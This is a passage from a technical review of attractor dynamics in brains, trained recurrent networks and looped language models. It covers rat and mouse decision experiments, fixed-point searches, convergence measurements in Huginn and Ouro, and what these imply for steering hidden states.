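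Three earlier attractor models did not fit this pattern. One is a neural version of drift diffusion, with a line attractor for the running total of evidence and a point attractor at each end. Another has two attractors, like Wang's network, and a track between them along which activity moves slowly. The third comes from trained recurrent networks and has a line attractor that the evidence enters at an angle. In all three, activity that strays from the line or track returns to it. Luo and colleagues found no such line or track early in the trial, when the autonomous dynamics were slow in both dimensions and activity on individual trials wandered away from the average path.

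They also built a restricted version of FINDR that could produce only the dynamics of these three models. It had far fewer parameters, which should have been an advantage on new data if one of the models were right, but it fitted consistently worse. The model from trained networks can produce a curved path, but its turn comes too early. Along the average path, activity still moves away from an unstable point in the middle towards one side or the other, as it would between two attractors, so these results don't count against attractors in general.

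Luo and colleagues used a simpler model to find the turn on individual trials. A running total drifts to a bound, as in drift diffusion, but each neuron responds to the total with one weight before the bound and another after. Because many neurons change their responses at once, the model can locate the change quite precisely. They call this moment the neurally inferred time of commitment (nTc) and detected one in 34.7% of trials. It came at widely varying times after the clicks began, sometimes a second or more before the rat moved, so it does not simply mark the start of the movement.

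If a rat has made up its mind at the nTc, only clicks before it should affect the choice. Luo and colleagues tested this on the 9,397 of their 55,057 trials that had at least 0.2 seconds of clicks both before and after the nTc. For each moment relative to the nTc, they estimated how strongly an excess of clicks on one side influenced the choice. This influence dropped abruptly to zero after the nTc. When they aligned trials to the start of the clicks instead, the abrupt drop became a smooth curve, like those in earlier studies. The rats were also less accurate on trials without a detectable nTc, and nTcs were more common when the evidence was stronger.

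This is good evidence that clicks stop affecting the decision at a moment set inside the brain, at least on the 17% of trials in the test. The test partly depends on the model, because Luo and colleagues fitted the model to the rats' choices as well as their neural activity, and the model assumes that evidence has no effect after the bound is reached. But FINDR, which does not make that assumption, had already shown a similar change from spikes and click times.

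This result is weaker evidence for an attractor. Luo and colleagues did not disturb the neurons in these trials. The clicks after commitment came from the same random trains as the clicks before it, so a much stronger burst of contrary evidence might still have reversed the choice. The autonomous dynamics also grew faster as the activity moved further from its starting point. The activity was therefore still moving quickly when the clicks stopped affecting the choice, so these rats seem to have committed before the state settled, if it settled at all.

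A click can lose its effect either because it moves the state and an attractor's dynamics then cancel the movement, or because a gate stops it from moving the state at all. Luo and colleagues found that clicks moved the recorded activity much less after the transition, which fits a gate at least as well as an attractor. The difference matters for steering because a vector added directly to a model's hidden state would bypass a gate on the input.

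### Disturbing a planned movement

Inagaki and colleagues (2019) studied mice that had to remember, through a delay, whether to lick left or right. During the delay, neurons in a premotor area called the anterior lateral motor cortex keep firing in a pattern that predicts the coming lick. The researchers used light to disrupt this activity briefly. Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025) report in their review *Embodied sensorimotor control* that the activity then either quickly returned to the pattern for the original choice or switched to the pattern for the other. When it switched, the mice made the wrong movement.

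The Simons Foundation's *How the Brain Holds On to Working Memory* (2019) contrasts a two-valley landscape with flat ground, where a ball stays wherever it is pushed, as on a line attractor. The activity in these mice behaved like a ball in the two-valley landscape. So did the one-unit network, in which the effect of a −0.9 push faded but a −1.0 push flipped the state.

Sometimes the activity switched to the wrong choice and stayed there until the mouse acted on it. These switches are strong evidence for two stable states, and they are more informative than the recoveries. If the brain were restoring the choice from an undisturbed copy, the activity would recover every time, as it would in a system with a single fixed point set by its input.

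The cause of that stability is less clear. According to the Simons Foundation, recordings from inside neurons showed no slowing of the cells' internal dynamics during the delay, and no change in how often they fired in bursts. This suggests that the stability comes from connections between neurons rather than from individual cells being slow to change, but those connections need not be local. Planning activity ramps up before a movement, and Almani and colleagues interpret the experiment as evidence for a discrete attractor driven from outside. An outside signal that is the same for both choices could keep both states stable without selecting between them.

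Other experiments suggest that the attractor extends beyond the area researchers disturb. When they disrupt the premotor area in only one hemisphere, recovery depends on input from the other. Almani and colleagues add that the cerebellum helps shape the attractor landscape. The stable system may therefore be a loop through several regions, and disturbing one of them may fail to change the choice because the others still hold it.

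Recovery can also depend on which brain area researchers disrupt and how long they wait afterward. In *Cortical feedback loops bind distributed representations of working memory*, researchers briefly silenced either a premotor or a visual area at the start of a memory delay. After premotor silencing, the memory signal recovered, and the animals made more errors only when the delay was shorter than 1.6 seconds. After visual silencing, the signal did not recover, and errors increased after both short and long delays. If the experiment had used only short delays, the two interventions would have looked equally disruptive.

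### Pushing along a line and across it

Some persistent states vary in intensity. In male mice, certain neurons in the hypothalamus appear to track the intensity of an aggressive state, and earlier modelling suggested that their activity moves along a line attractor as the intensity changes. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*.

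The imaging method requires a mouse to keep its head still, so the mouse cannot fight. Vinograd and colleagues instead had the mouse watch others fight, because many of these neurons also respond then. A statistical model of the recorded activity identified a slow dimension, which ran along the line, and a faster one at right angles to it. The researchers then removed the other mice and chose the five neurons that contributed most to one of the dimensions and responded reliably to light. They stimulated these neurons for two seconds at a time, with 20 seconds between pulses.

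In eight mice, the effects of pulses along the line added up. Activity declined slowly after each pulse but stayed above its original level, so the next pulse took it higher, until it levelled off after the third. In seven mice, the effect of pulses across the line faded between pulses. When the researchers moved activity up the line and then pushed it off the line, it returned to its new position on the line rather than to the original baseline, as a line attractor predicts. Stimulating randomly chosen neurons that belonged to neither dimension did not move activity along either one.

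The line is only approximate, because activity on it slowly decays. Vinograd and colleagues give a time constant of roughly 50 to 200 seconds for the slow dimension, so a displacement along it shrinks by 10% to 33% in 20 seconds. Decay this slow still lets the effects of successive pulses add up. The experiment therefore shows slow decay in one direction and fast decay in another, which does not require a perfect line of fixed points. The stimulation caused no obvious change in the mice's behaviour, so it is unclear whether it made them feel or act more aggressive.

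Vinograd and colleagues also asked whether this part of the hypothalamus produces the stability or receives it from a slowly changing signal elsewhere. The effects of the light pulses still added up after the researchers removed the other mice, even in slow-dimension neurons that the light had not targeted. Across eight mice, stronger connections among these neurons were associated with slower decay along the line (*r*² = 0.87), but not with how quickly activity rose when an intruder appeared. Outside input may therefore drive the rise while local connections help to maintain the level. These results are stronger evidence for local stability than a recording could provide, although the experiment did not cut the connections to other regions.

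In simulations using the measured connection density, networks with only fast synapses could not hold activity for long enough, but networks with much slower chemical signalling, lasting about 20 seconds, could. The persistence may therefore come partly from slow chemical signalling and partly from the pattern of connections.

Liu, Nair and colleagues (2024), from the same laboratory, found a similar line attractor in female mice (*Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*). When they briefly inhibited the network in three mice during mating, activity left the line and then returned to the nearest stable point on it. The attractor depended on hormones and appeared and disappeared over the oestrus cycle, so the same circuit can have an attractor one day and lack it a few days later. Similarly, the number of stable responses in Ceni and colleagues' trained networks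 varied with the input.

### Changes of mind

People sometimes reverse a decision after they have started to act on it. *Changes of Mind in an Attractor Network of Decision-Making* (Albantakis and Deco, 2011) describes an experiment by Resulaj and colleagues (2009) in which people moved a handle to a left or right target to report which way a set of dots was moving. The dots vanished as soon as the handle left its starting position, but people still occasionally set off towards one target and then turned to the other. These changes improved their overall accuracy.

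Subjects could change their minds after an initial decision because some of the evidence had not yet reached the brain areas involved in the decision. A signal takes about 200 milliseconds to get there from the eye, and preparing and starting a movement takes about 180, so up to about 380 milliseconds of evidence can arrive after the initial decision. Resulaj and colleagues found that random fluctuations in the dots during this window correlated with changes of mind.

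Albantakis and Deco reproduced such reversals, which seem hard to reconcile with attractors, in a 1,000-neuron version of Wang's network. They counted a first decision when one group reached 44 spikes per second and led the other by at least 10. If the other group then met the same conditions within 380 milliseconds, they counted a change of mind. With the settings that matched people's behaviour, the threshold of 44 lay close to the boundary of the winner's basin. The first decision therefore came when the state was only just entering the basin, where fluctuations not much larger than those behind that decision could still reverse it. Deeper in the basin, only strong fluctuations could reverse it. In Wang's original simulations, by contrast, a true reversal required contrary evidence substantially stronger than the original evidence.

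The frequency of changes of mind also depended on how much input the two groups shared. When the shared input is high enough, a third stable state appears in which both groups fire at moderate rates. Near that level of input, the groups' firing rates diverge slowly. Albantakis and Deco matched the human data with a shared input of 155 spikes per second, which is close to that level. An input of 95 produced too few changes of mind, and with 195 the network stayed undecided in most of the hardest trials.

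This leads to a prediction that could help distinguish the attractor model from drift diffusion. Suppose 20% of the dots move left and 10% move right, and then both figures rise by 20 percentage points. The difference is the same, so a drift model that tracks only the difference predicts no change, provided the randomness of the evidence also stays the same. The attractor model predicts faster but less accurate decisions, with more changes of mind. The existing behavioural data do not decide between the models. Resulaj and colleagues explained their results with an extended drift model, and Albantakis and Deco fitted the same results by adjusting their network's settings by hand.

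*A Multiple-Choice Task with Changes of Mind* (Albantakis, Branzi and colleagues, 2012) extended the experiment to four possible directions. The 14 participants made more initial errors with four options than with two, but did not change their minds significantly more often. People who responded faster tended to change their minds more often, and an attractor model could reproduce this pattern with a lower threshold for acting. A simple race model, in which the options do not inhibit one another, could not account for the data.

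Starting to act is therefore not the same as committing, and some of the most easily reversed decisions may be those that someone acts on early. The same could be true of the draft answers Ouro produces after each loop. A draft shows which answer is ahead, but the state may still be near the edge of that answer's basin.

### From brains to looped models

These experiments show that brains can hold rival stable states and cancel some pushes while preserving others. Whether looped models do the same depends partly on whether their tasks require it. The mice in the licking experiment had to remember a choice after the cue had gone, which requires a self-sustaining state. A model with input injection can recompute its answer from the prompt at every loop, so training may be less likely to produce such states. Ouro lacks input injection, so it is more comparable to the mice, but it normally runs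 for only four loops.

Brains are also noisier than looped models. Neurons fire irregularly, so a brain that could not correct small errors would soon lose a stored choice. Once a looped model has its starting state and prompt, its updates are usually deterministic apart from tiny rounding errors. It could therefore carry an answer through many loops without tending to return to that answer after its state is disturbed. Wang's network also has mutual inhibition built in, whereas a looped transformer would have to learn something equivalent.

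The rats in the click task received new evidence throughout each trial, whereas a looped model normally receives the same prompt at every loop. If the model's answer stops changing, it may have finished processing that prompt. To test whether the model has stopped responding to evidence, researchers would have to change the prompt partway through, as in the switching test on the one-unit network.

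Outside support is also possible in a looped transformer, which keeps a separate vector for each token and passes information between them through attention. If researchers push only the vector at the last token, the others may restore the original answer, much as one hemisphere helps the other to recover. Pushing all the vectors that carry the answer would test this. The test is far easier in a model than in a brain, because researchers can read and change every number in the hidden state. They can also run the same trial with and without the push and compute *F* directly, whereas Luo and colleagues had to estimate it.

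## Trained recurrent networks whose fixed points can be computed

Researchers know an artificial network's update rule exactly, unlike that of a rat's brain, so they can solve for its fixed points, the states that the update leaves unchanged. They have mostly done this for recurrent networks with at most a few thousand units. Unlike looped models, these networks usually take in a new sequence item at each update.

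### Searching for states that do not move

Running a network until it settles will find its attractors but not its unstable fixed points, which often mark the boundaries between basins. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced a search that finds both. For a network that updates in steps, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) gives their method as minimising

$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|F(h,x)-h\|^2,$$

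which is half the squared distance that one update moves the state. It is zero only at a fixed point. The search starts from a state that the network visited during its task and adjusts *h* to make *q* smaller, without running the network forward. After repeating this from many starting states, researchers compute the Jacobian at each point they have found and read its stability from the eigenvalues.

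In the one-unit network with *w* = 2, running the update from 0.3 leads to the attractor at 0.957, but minimising *q* from 0.3 leads to 0, the basin boundary. Under the sustained push of −0.6, there is no positive fixed point, and a search from the positive side stops near 0.74, where each update moves the state by only about 0.03. Sussillo and Barak call such a remnant of a fixed point a ghost. They deliberately keep these slow points, because a state that barely moves during a task can serve the same function as a stable one.

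Sussillo and Barak's main example is a network of 1,000 units that stores three bits. Each of three inputs occasionally sends a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output has to hold the sign of the latest pulse. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits. Most of the others were saddles, which attract the state along every direction except one. As Sussillo and Barak strengthened a pulse in small steps, the state passed closer to a saddle before returning, until a strong enough pulse carried it past the saddle to a different memory.

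They searched for this network's fixed points with the inputs switched off. A second network produced a wave whose frequency depended on a constant input, and that network's fixed points existed only while the input was on. A looped model with input injection resembles the second network, so researchers would have to repeat the search for every prompt.

### A classifier that keeps a running total

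*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to networks that read a review word by word and then classify it as positive or negative. The main example is an LSTM, a standard recurrent design, which was correct on about 95% of Yelp reviews.

They first removed the input and released the network from states that had occurred during real reviews. Wherever it started, the network's state almost stopped moving within a few steps. The search then found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve, with negative judgements towards one end and positive ones towards the other. The state's final position along the curve determines the verdict. In a review that calls the food "delicious" and then the service "bad", "delicious" pushes the state towards the positive end, the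 neutral words after it leave the state roughly where it is, and "bad" pushes it back.

At each fixed point, one eigenvalue is very close to 1, so a displacement in that mode takes about 1,000 words to shrink to 37% of its size. The next two modes take about 100 words, and the rest are faster. Over an average Yelp review, about 175 words, a displacement keeps about 84% of its size in the slowest mode, about 17% in each of the next two, and almost none in the rest.

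To find what remains of a particular push *p*, Maheswaranathan and colleagues split it into modes. After *k* more words, the remainder is approximately

$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k\, r_a\,(\ell_a \cdot p),$$

where *λ*ₐ is the eigenvalue of mode *a*, and *r*ₐ and *ℓ*ₐ are its right and left eigenvectors. Once the fast modes have died out, only the slowest term matters. Its *r* points along the line of fixed points, and *ℓ*·*p* gives the distance the state ends up moving along it. The two vectors need not point the same way, so it can be misleading to judge a push by its angle to the line. Take the update

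$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose fixed points are all the states with a second number of 0. A push of (0, 1) is at right angles to this line, but it becomes (0.5, 0.5), then (0.75, 0.25), and ends as a permanent shift of (1, 0). A push of (1, −1) seems to be partly along the line, yet it fades completely. For steering, this means that the direction in which positive and negative states differ is not necessarily the most efficient direction to push.

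In the LSTM, *ℓ*·*p* was positive for favourable words, negative for unfavourable ones and close to zero for neutral ones, so the network was mostly counting favourable words against unfavourable ones. Its judgement lasts but is not a commitment that resists new evidence, because a word has about the same effect whether it comes early or late. A push along the slow mode would act like a few extra words of praise or criticism.

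*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) describes a network trained on an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" reverses the next four. Each of these words pushes the state into modes that decay over roughly the span of words it modifies. Until the push fades, it changes how far the following words move the state along the line. A brief push off the line could therefore leave a permanent change if informative words arrive before it fades.

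All of this analysis relies on linear approximations. The approximation was off by about 10% for a single step, but the errors accumulated, and a fully linearised network classified reviews much less accurately than the original. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also tested only the changes that input words cause in the network's state, which the network had learned to handle. They did not test arbitrary changes to the state.

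The same mechanism appeared in nearly all the tested combinations of four network designs and three datasets. With more than two categories, the line becomes a higher-dimensional shape. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), a classifier with three categories has a triangle of attracting states, and one with *N* has the equivalent shape in *N* − 1 dimensions. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* reports that networks trained on the same task can have very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. Whether a network ends up with a line or separate attractors seems to depend a good deal on the task.

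### Measuring the push that changes a memory

A network that stores bits stays in its current state after a small push and switches to another after a large one. *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* (Ceni, Ashwin and Livi, 2019) gives a way to measure how large a push is needed to cause a switch. An excitable network attractor is a set of stable states together with the possible switches between them, each of which requires a push above some threshold. The excitability threshold from state A to state B is the distance from A to the nearest point in B's basin. It measures basin width in the direction that requires the smallest push, separately for each destination state.

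In a network with hundreds of units, inputs may never push the state in the easiest direction. Ceni and colleagues therefore define a second, input-driven threshold, which considers only states that inputs can reach and so is never smaller than the first. To estimate it, they find the stable states with Sussillo and Barak's search, record how each input pulse moves the state when it is near one of them, and identify the few directions that account for most of this movement. They then lay a grid of points around the stable state in those directions, run the network without input from each point, and see where it ends up. The estimated threshold is the distance from the stable state to the closest point that leads to B.

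They tested the method on a two-neuron network they had designed by hand to store two bits. Moving from the state near (−1, 1) to the one near (1, 1) took a push of 0.49, but the reverse took 1.39. Switching between two answers can therefore be easy in one direction and hard in the other, so a steering experiment that tries only one direction would give a misleading picture of how hard it is to switch between them.

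In trained networks of 500 neurons, the stable states lay in a plane, and the network's state stayed close to it most of the time. But the input pulses that switched the memory moved the state out of the plane. Researchers often simplify hidden states by keeping only the directions with the most variation, which here would have discarded directions needed to switch the memory.

One of these networks made occasional errors although its average error was low. The search found two spurious fixed points, which are stable states that the task did not call for. At one of them the output was (−0.84, −0.40) when it should have been (−1, −1), and the network made a visible error when it slipped into that state. The average error would not have revealed either point. Ceni and colleagues also compared two networks with almost the same training error. One broke down when the noise reached a standard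 deviation of 0.08 and the other only at 0.14. The less robust network had easier routes to wrong states, as the thresholds would predict, though two networks are too few to show how well the prediction holds in general.

### Lines of stable states are rarely exact

An exact line attractor needs an eigenvalue of exactly 1 in discrete time, or exactly 0 in continuous time, where the eigenvalue is a rate of growth. Almost any change to the weights breaks this condition. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with two neurons that inhibit each other. Each receives an input of 1 minus the other's activity, and neither's activity can go below zero. Every state in which the two activities add up to 1 is a fixed point. The eigenvalue is 0 along this line of states and −2 across it.

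If the mutual inhibition becomes 1% weaker, the rate along the line changes to −0.01, and all states drift to a single stable point in the middle. If it becomes 1% stronger, the rate changes to +0.01, and the states drift to one of two stable points at the ends. A small change in the weights can therefore turn a line attractor into an input-set fixed point or a multistable system. But a displacement along the line takes about 100 units of time to shrink or grow by a factor of e, while a push across the line shrinks by that factor in half a unit, so the three systems would be hard to tell apart over ten units.

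Ságodi and colleagues show that this holds generally, as long as the attraction towards the line is strong and the change to the weights is small. A slow curve then survives close to the original line and still attracts nearby states. The average error in the stored value after time *t* is at most *t* times the fastest drift speed on the curve. The same result covers rings, which can store an angle. In a six-neuron model of a fly's sense of direction, random changes to the weights broke the ring into 2 to 12 separate fixed points, but the ring-shaped path remained.

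They also trained networks of 64, 128 and 256 units to remember an angle or keep track of a changing one, with noise added to the hidden state during training. All the successful solutions they examined had a slow ring, usually with separate stable points on it. Some networks performed equally well over the 256 steps used in training but very differently over longer runs. In the longer runs, the error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points.

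These results complicate any claim that a looped model has several stable answers. Suppose a model always ends in one of five states when run for thousands of loops. If it normally runs for 32 loops, it may never get near any of them, and in practice its state may stay wherever a push leaves it. How fast the state drifts over the normal number of loops would be more informative than the number of final states.

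### Stronger attraction can make a controller worse

If attractors protect a state from noise, it might seem sensible to build strong ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Attractor Networks*, tried this in a robot controller. A large pretrained model encodes the camera images and the instruction as a context *c*. A much smaller network then turns the context into movements by updating a latent state *z* of 64 numbers for five steps, according to

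$$\dot z = -\nabla U(z;c) + b(z;c).$$

The first term moves the state downhill on a learned landscape *U*, and the second adds a drift. Each basin is meant to correspond to one kind of behaviour. When the context changes enough, the current basin disappears in a fold bifurcation, and the state lingers near where the attractor was (its "ghost") before moving to another basin.

The researchers then changed the design in four ways and ran each version on ten simulated tabletop tasks, with 20 trials per task. The per-step contraction in the table measures how quickly states converge, and the offline error is the difference between the predicted movements and recorded demonstrations.

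| Change to the controller | Tasks completed | Per-step contraction | Offline error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 40% | 0.0094 |
| Push different tasks' end states apart | 74.5% | about 40% | 0.0094 |
| Pull each trajectory towards an attractor | 65.5% | 85% | 0.0087 |
| Confine the attractor to 16 of the 64 numbers | 77.5% | 97% | 0.0073 |
| Use a fixed quartic landscape | 72.5% | 33% | 0.0073 |

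Every change lowered the success rate, even though none raised the offline error. Wang and colleagues conclude that shallow basins work best because the state can still be refined to suit the situation. The clearest evidence is the 16-point fall after they added the pull towards an attractor. With 200 trials per version, the difference between two success rates has a standard error of about four points, so the four-point fall could easily be noise. The quartic landscape slowed convergence, so its result is weak evidence about stronger attraction. The experiment also measured contraction, which is closer to return rate than to basin depth.

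In a separate test on recorded robot data, the researchers penalized the slope of the landscape at the final state to make states end at the bottom of a basin. Training instead reduced the penalty by making the landscape almost flat everywhere, which removed the attraction. The error in the predicted movements hardly changed, so the problem could be detected only by inspecting the landscape.

Wang and colleagues also gave the robot a wrong instruction at first and corrected it after 50, 100 or 150 steps. For one pair of tasks, the recurrent controller then succeeded in only 30%, 5% and 25% of trials. Attractors are unlikely to be the main cause of these failures, because a feed-forward controller, which has no attractors, did worse, at 5%, 0% and 0%. A version of the recurrent controller that carried its latent state from one decision to the next reached 30%, 15% and 30%, so this did not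 make the robot harder to correct.

### What remains out of reach in large models

The Continuous Thought Machine, an image classifier with 4,096 neurons that updates its state 50 times per image, is probably the largest network whose fixed points researchers have analyzed this thoroughly. Hannagan (2026), in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, froze the network's memory at a given step and repeated the update until the state settled, which it did in 3,055 of 3,072 cases. He then restarted it 3,456 times from random states and from states belonging to other images. Every restart reached the same fixed point as before, which suggests that the image and the memory together determine a single stable state. The median spectral radius was 0.15, so small pushes to the state fade quickly, although a push in the most sensitive direction typically first grows about threefold.

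An untrained copy of the network also had attracting fixed points, with a median spectral radius of only 0.05, so finding an attractor does not prove that training taught a model to hold on to an answer. Freezing the memory also limits the test, because in a normal run the memory changes at every step and the fixed point moves with it. If the classifier does commit to an answer, the commitment may be in the memory, where Hannagan's restarts could not have dislodged it.

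Looped language models are much larger. With a few thousand numbers for each of 1,000 tokens, the hidden state has several million entries and its full Jacobian has more than ten trillion. Researchers can still estimate the largest eigenvalues without computing the full matrix, and they can minimise *q* from as many starting states as their compute allows. Mapping the basins is harder because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of directions. Ceni and colleagues used 12 grid points along each of three directions, or 1,728 runs per attractor, and the same grid in ten directions would take about 62 billion. In a model of this size, a push whose effect fades gives only a lower limit on the distance to the basin boundary in the direction tested.

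## Observed trajectories: do latent reasoning steps settle?

Nobody can fully map the basins of a looped language model, so much of the evidence comes from running such models undisturbed and recording the hidden state after every loop. Geiping and colleagues did this for Huginn. They took each token's state after 128 loops as an approximate end point and measured how far the state was from it at every earlier loop. The states for many tokens settled, even though the model was trained only to predict the next token and was not rewarded for settling. The states for the key words of a question took longer to settle.

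Some tokens behaved differently. In a maths problem that began with Claire making a 3-egg omelette, the state for "3" kept circling, a pattern Geiping and colleagues call an orbit. In another prompt, the state for "wrong" drifted steadily in one direction. They call this pattern a slider and suggest it might be a way of counting loops. They showed these patterns for a handful of tokens.

Blayney and colleagues later counted how common such patterns are, using the test questions of GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. When the question stood alone, only about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens failed to reach a fixed point. The figure rose to 0.14% when the question followed a long description of Huginn's personality, the prompt Geiping and colleagues had used for their orbit plots. By this count, orbits are real but rare. However, the count would miss small orbits, because it treated a token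 as settled if its state had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the final state in 90% of loops, and two vectors that similar can still point 18 degrees apart.

### A fixed point for each layer

Huginn's loop contains four layers, and a state that is the same after every loop can still change a good deal within one. For example, suppose a loop has two layers, where the first halves the state and adds 3, and the second subtracts 3. A state of 0 becomes 3 after the first layer and returns to 0 after the second. Blayney and colleagues prove that, in general, if the whole block has a fixed point, then each layer's output also repeats from loop to loop. The state therefore follows a cycle, with a separate fixed point for each layer.

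They found such cycles in Huginn, in a Llama model that other researchers had converted into a looped model, and in Parcae, which is also a looped model with input injection. Anyone testing whether a state returns after a push should therefore compare it with earlier states at the same layer, because a comparison across layers would show movement even in a model that has settled.

Much of this stability seems to come from the architecture. Blayney and colleagues also ran untrained 12-layer models with several arrangements of normalisation, the operation that rescales a state to a standard size. The state settled under most arrangements with input injection, but under none without it. Ouro's arrangement was unstable even with injection. As with Hannagan's untrained image classifier, a fixed point may therefore be unrelated to any answer the model has learned to hold.

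### Steps that shrink and steps that turn

The speed of settling matters for steering because a small push should fade at about the same rate as the state's own remaining error in that direction. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (Logan, 2026) measured this speed in a 57-million-parameter looped model with input injection. It compared the model's next-token probabilities after each loop with those from the loop before, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The average divergence fell from 0.39 at the second loop to 0.00054 at the eighth and 0.0000085 at the sixteenth. The median token had settled by loop six, but about 10% of tokens were still changing after eight loops, the average number used in training. Spaces settled earliest and content words last.

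Between loops 8 and 16, the divergence fell to about 60% of its previous value with each loop. For small differences, the divergence grows with the square of the change in the probabilities, so the change shrank to about 77% (√0.6) of its size per loop. If the hidden state follows the same pattern, a small push in the direction that decays most slowly would take about nine loops to fall to a tenth of its size, so some of it would remain in a model that stops after eight loops.

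Steps can shrink without the state settling. If successive steps have lengths of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and all point the same way, the total distance grows without limit. But if each step is 77% as long as the last, the remaining distance is at most about 3.3 times the length of the latest step. Logan's measurements look like the second case, since the divergence falls by a roughly constant factor per loop.

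In *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025) trained a small GPT-2-style model with three separately looped groups of layers. Within each group, the steps became short after 5 to 10 loops. The cosine between successive steps levelled off at about 0.5 to 0.65, so each step turned roughly 50 to 60 degrees from the one before. A state heading straight for a target would have a cosine of 1, so these states seem to spiral inwards. Stopping the looping as soon as the steps were short made predictions worse at the looser thresholds, but waiting until successive steps were nearly identical avoided this. A short step is therefore an unreliable sign that the computation has finished, at least in this small model.

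*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska et al., 2026) made the broadest comparison, covering eight models. It counted a token as settled if its last steps were less than a quarter as long as its first ones. It found that 98–100% of tokens settled in the three models with input injection and in LoopUS, which has no injection but has a gate in its loop that smooths changes. In Ouro, 93–96% of tokens settled in the 2.6-billion-parameter version but only 10–19% in the 1.4-billion one. Further training on reasoning raised the smaller model's share to 40–62%. Steps can therefore shrink without input injection. But Ouro ran for just six loops here, and the larger model's state might still drift in a longer run, as the smaller one's did over 128 loops.

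### Whether leftover oscillation does any work

A state that spirals, or flips from side to side, takes longer to come to rest. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, tested whether this motion contributes to the answer. They used two puzzle solvers, HRM and FPRM, the second of which stops when its state reaches a fixed point. Near a solution, they split the remaining error into a slow oscillating part *u* and everything else, *e*:

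$$u_{t+1} = S\,u_t, \qquad e_{t+1} = A\,e_t + B\,u_t.$$

For example, suppose *S*, *A* and *B* are single numbers, with *S* = −0.9, *A* = 0.5 and *B* = 1. On its own, *e* would fall below 1% of its starting size in seven updates. But *u* takes 44 updates to fall that far, changing sign at each one, and it keeps disturbing *e* in the meantime, so the whole state settles at the slower rate of *u*.

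Park and Rusch then removed *u* once, near the solution, and let the solver continue as usual. It settled sooner, by about as much as the Jacobian predicted, and its answer did not change, so the oscillation was only causing delay at that stage. When they suppressed FPRM's oscillation persistently, starting before its answer had stabilised, its performance got worse. The same kind of motion can evidently be part of the computation early in a run and a leftover later on, and the two cannot be told apart by shape. Park and Rusch did not test language models, so Huginn's orbits could be either.

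Waiting for the whole state to stop changing may therefore identify the commitment too late. Park and Rusch's own design, the Quotient Recurrent Reasoner, deals with this by ignoring certain rotations of the state. The state can keep rotating after the part that determines the answer has converged.

### The preferred answer holds while its scores change

Olszowiec and colleagues also recorded when each model's top-ranked next token last changed, which is commitment in the sense used here, applied to single tokens. In Parcae, the four versions of Ouro and a converted OLMo model, 76–89% of answer tokens were final after the first loop. Huginn's tokens settled more gradually, with 33% final after one loop and 90% after 8 to 11 of its 16 loops.

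In the models whose top token stopped changing early, 73–88% of the total change in the output probabilities came afterward. Ouro's learned stopping gate ended the computation three or four loops after the top token had stopped changing.

These figures are limited evidence about reasoning, because much of any written answer consists of words that are easy to predict, and a model can settle on the next word without having settled on the solution. The number of switches per token differed by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest levels of a set of maths problems. This may be because these models work through hard problems mainly in the text they write, and use the loops to choose each word.

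A large change in scores can also leave the highest-scoring answer unchanged. Suppose three candidate answers, A, B and C, score −1.0, −1.3 and −2.5 partway through the loops, and −0.4, −0.9 and −1.2 at the end. C's score rises by 1.3, more than four times A's initial lead of 0.3 over B, yet A still wins. All three scores rise, but only the differences between them determine the winner. A gains more than B, and C gains the most but starts too far behind to overtake A.

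Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, separated these effects in Huginn and Ouro-1.4B, using 32 questions from each of two multiple-choice tests. They looked for the earliest depth at which the remaining score changes could not alter the top-scoring answer. A simple rule finds this depth by comparing the top answer's margin with the largest possible shift between any two answers. When they accounted for which answers gained and how far behind those answers were, the depth was earlier by a further 22–34% of the full run.

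The calculation uses the final scores, so it cannot identify a commitment as it happens. But it shows how an answer can stay the same without an attractor. In the example, A stays ahead because the later changes happen not to favour a close rival. Nothing pulls the scores back towards earlier values, so a deliberate push towards B might well succeed.

### Running past the trained number of loops

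If Ouro had reached a stable answer by its fourth loop, extra loops should do no harm. In fact they do a great deal. *Depth-recurrent LM probe artifacts*, a data release on Hugging Face, gives Ouro-1.4B's accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a harder set of maths problems, when the model runs for a fixed number of loops:

| Loops | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
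| GSM8K | 20.3% | 63.5% | 79.0% | 74.2% | 70.7% | 59.1% | 42.5% | 25.6% |
| MATH-500 | 24.4% | 61.2% | 73.2% | 72.0% | 67.0% | 53.4% | 28.6% | 14.8% |

At twenty loops, the model's GSM8K accuracy is 1.7%, and its text degenerates into repetition. Huginn does not collapse like this. In tests by Olszowiec and colleagues, its accuracy at predicting the next token of a prompt rose from 45% to 62% over 16 loops without ever falling, with most of the gain in the first ten.

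Ouro and Huginn differ in many ways, so comparing them is not enough to show that instability causes the collapse. Blayney and colleagues isolated the effect of instability in small versions of Parcae by fixing the fraction *ρ* of the state that carries over directly from one loop to the next. They trained each version with at most 16 loops. When they ran more loops, prediction error stayed level with *ρ* = 0.25 but rose with *ρ* = 1, where the state kept growing.

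Training with a varying number of loops also matters, because input injection alone did not stop loss from rising when a small model ran extra loops. Logan trained the model with input injection, always using four loops, and its prediction loss rose from 1.97 at four loops to 2.50 at sixteen. A matching model trained with random numbers of loops had a loss of about 1.88 at both loop counts.

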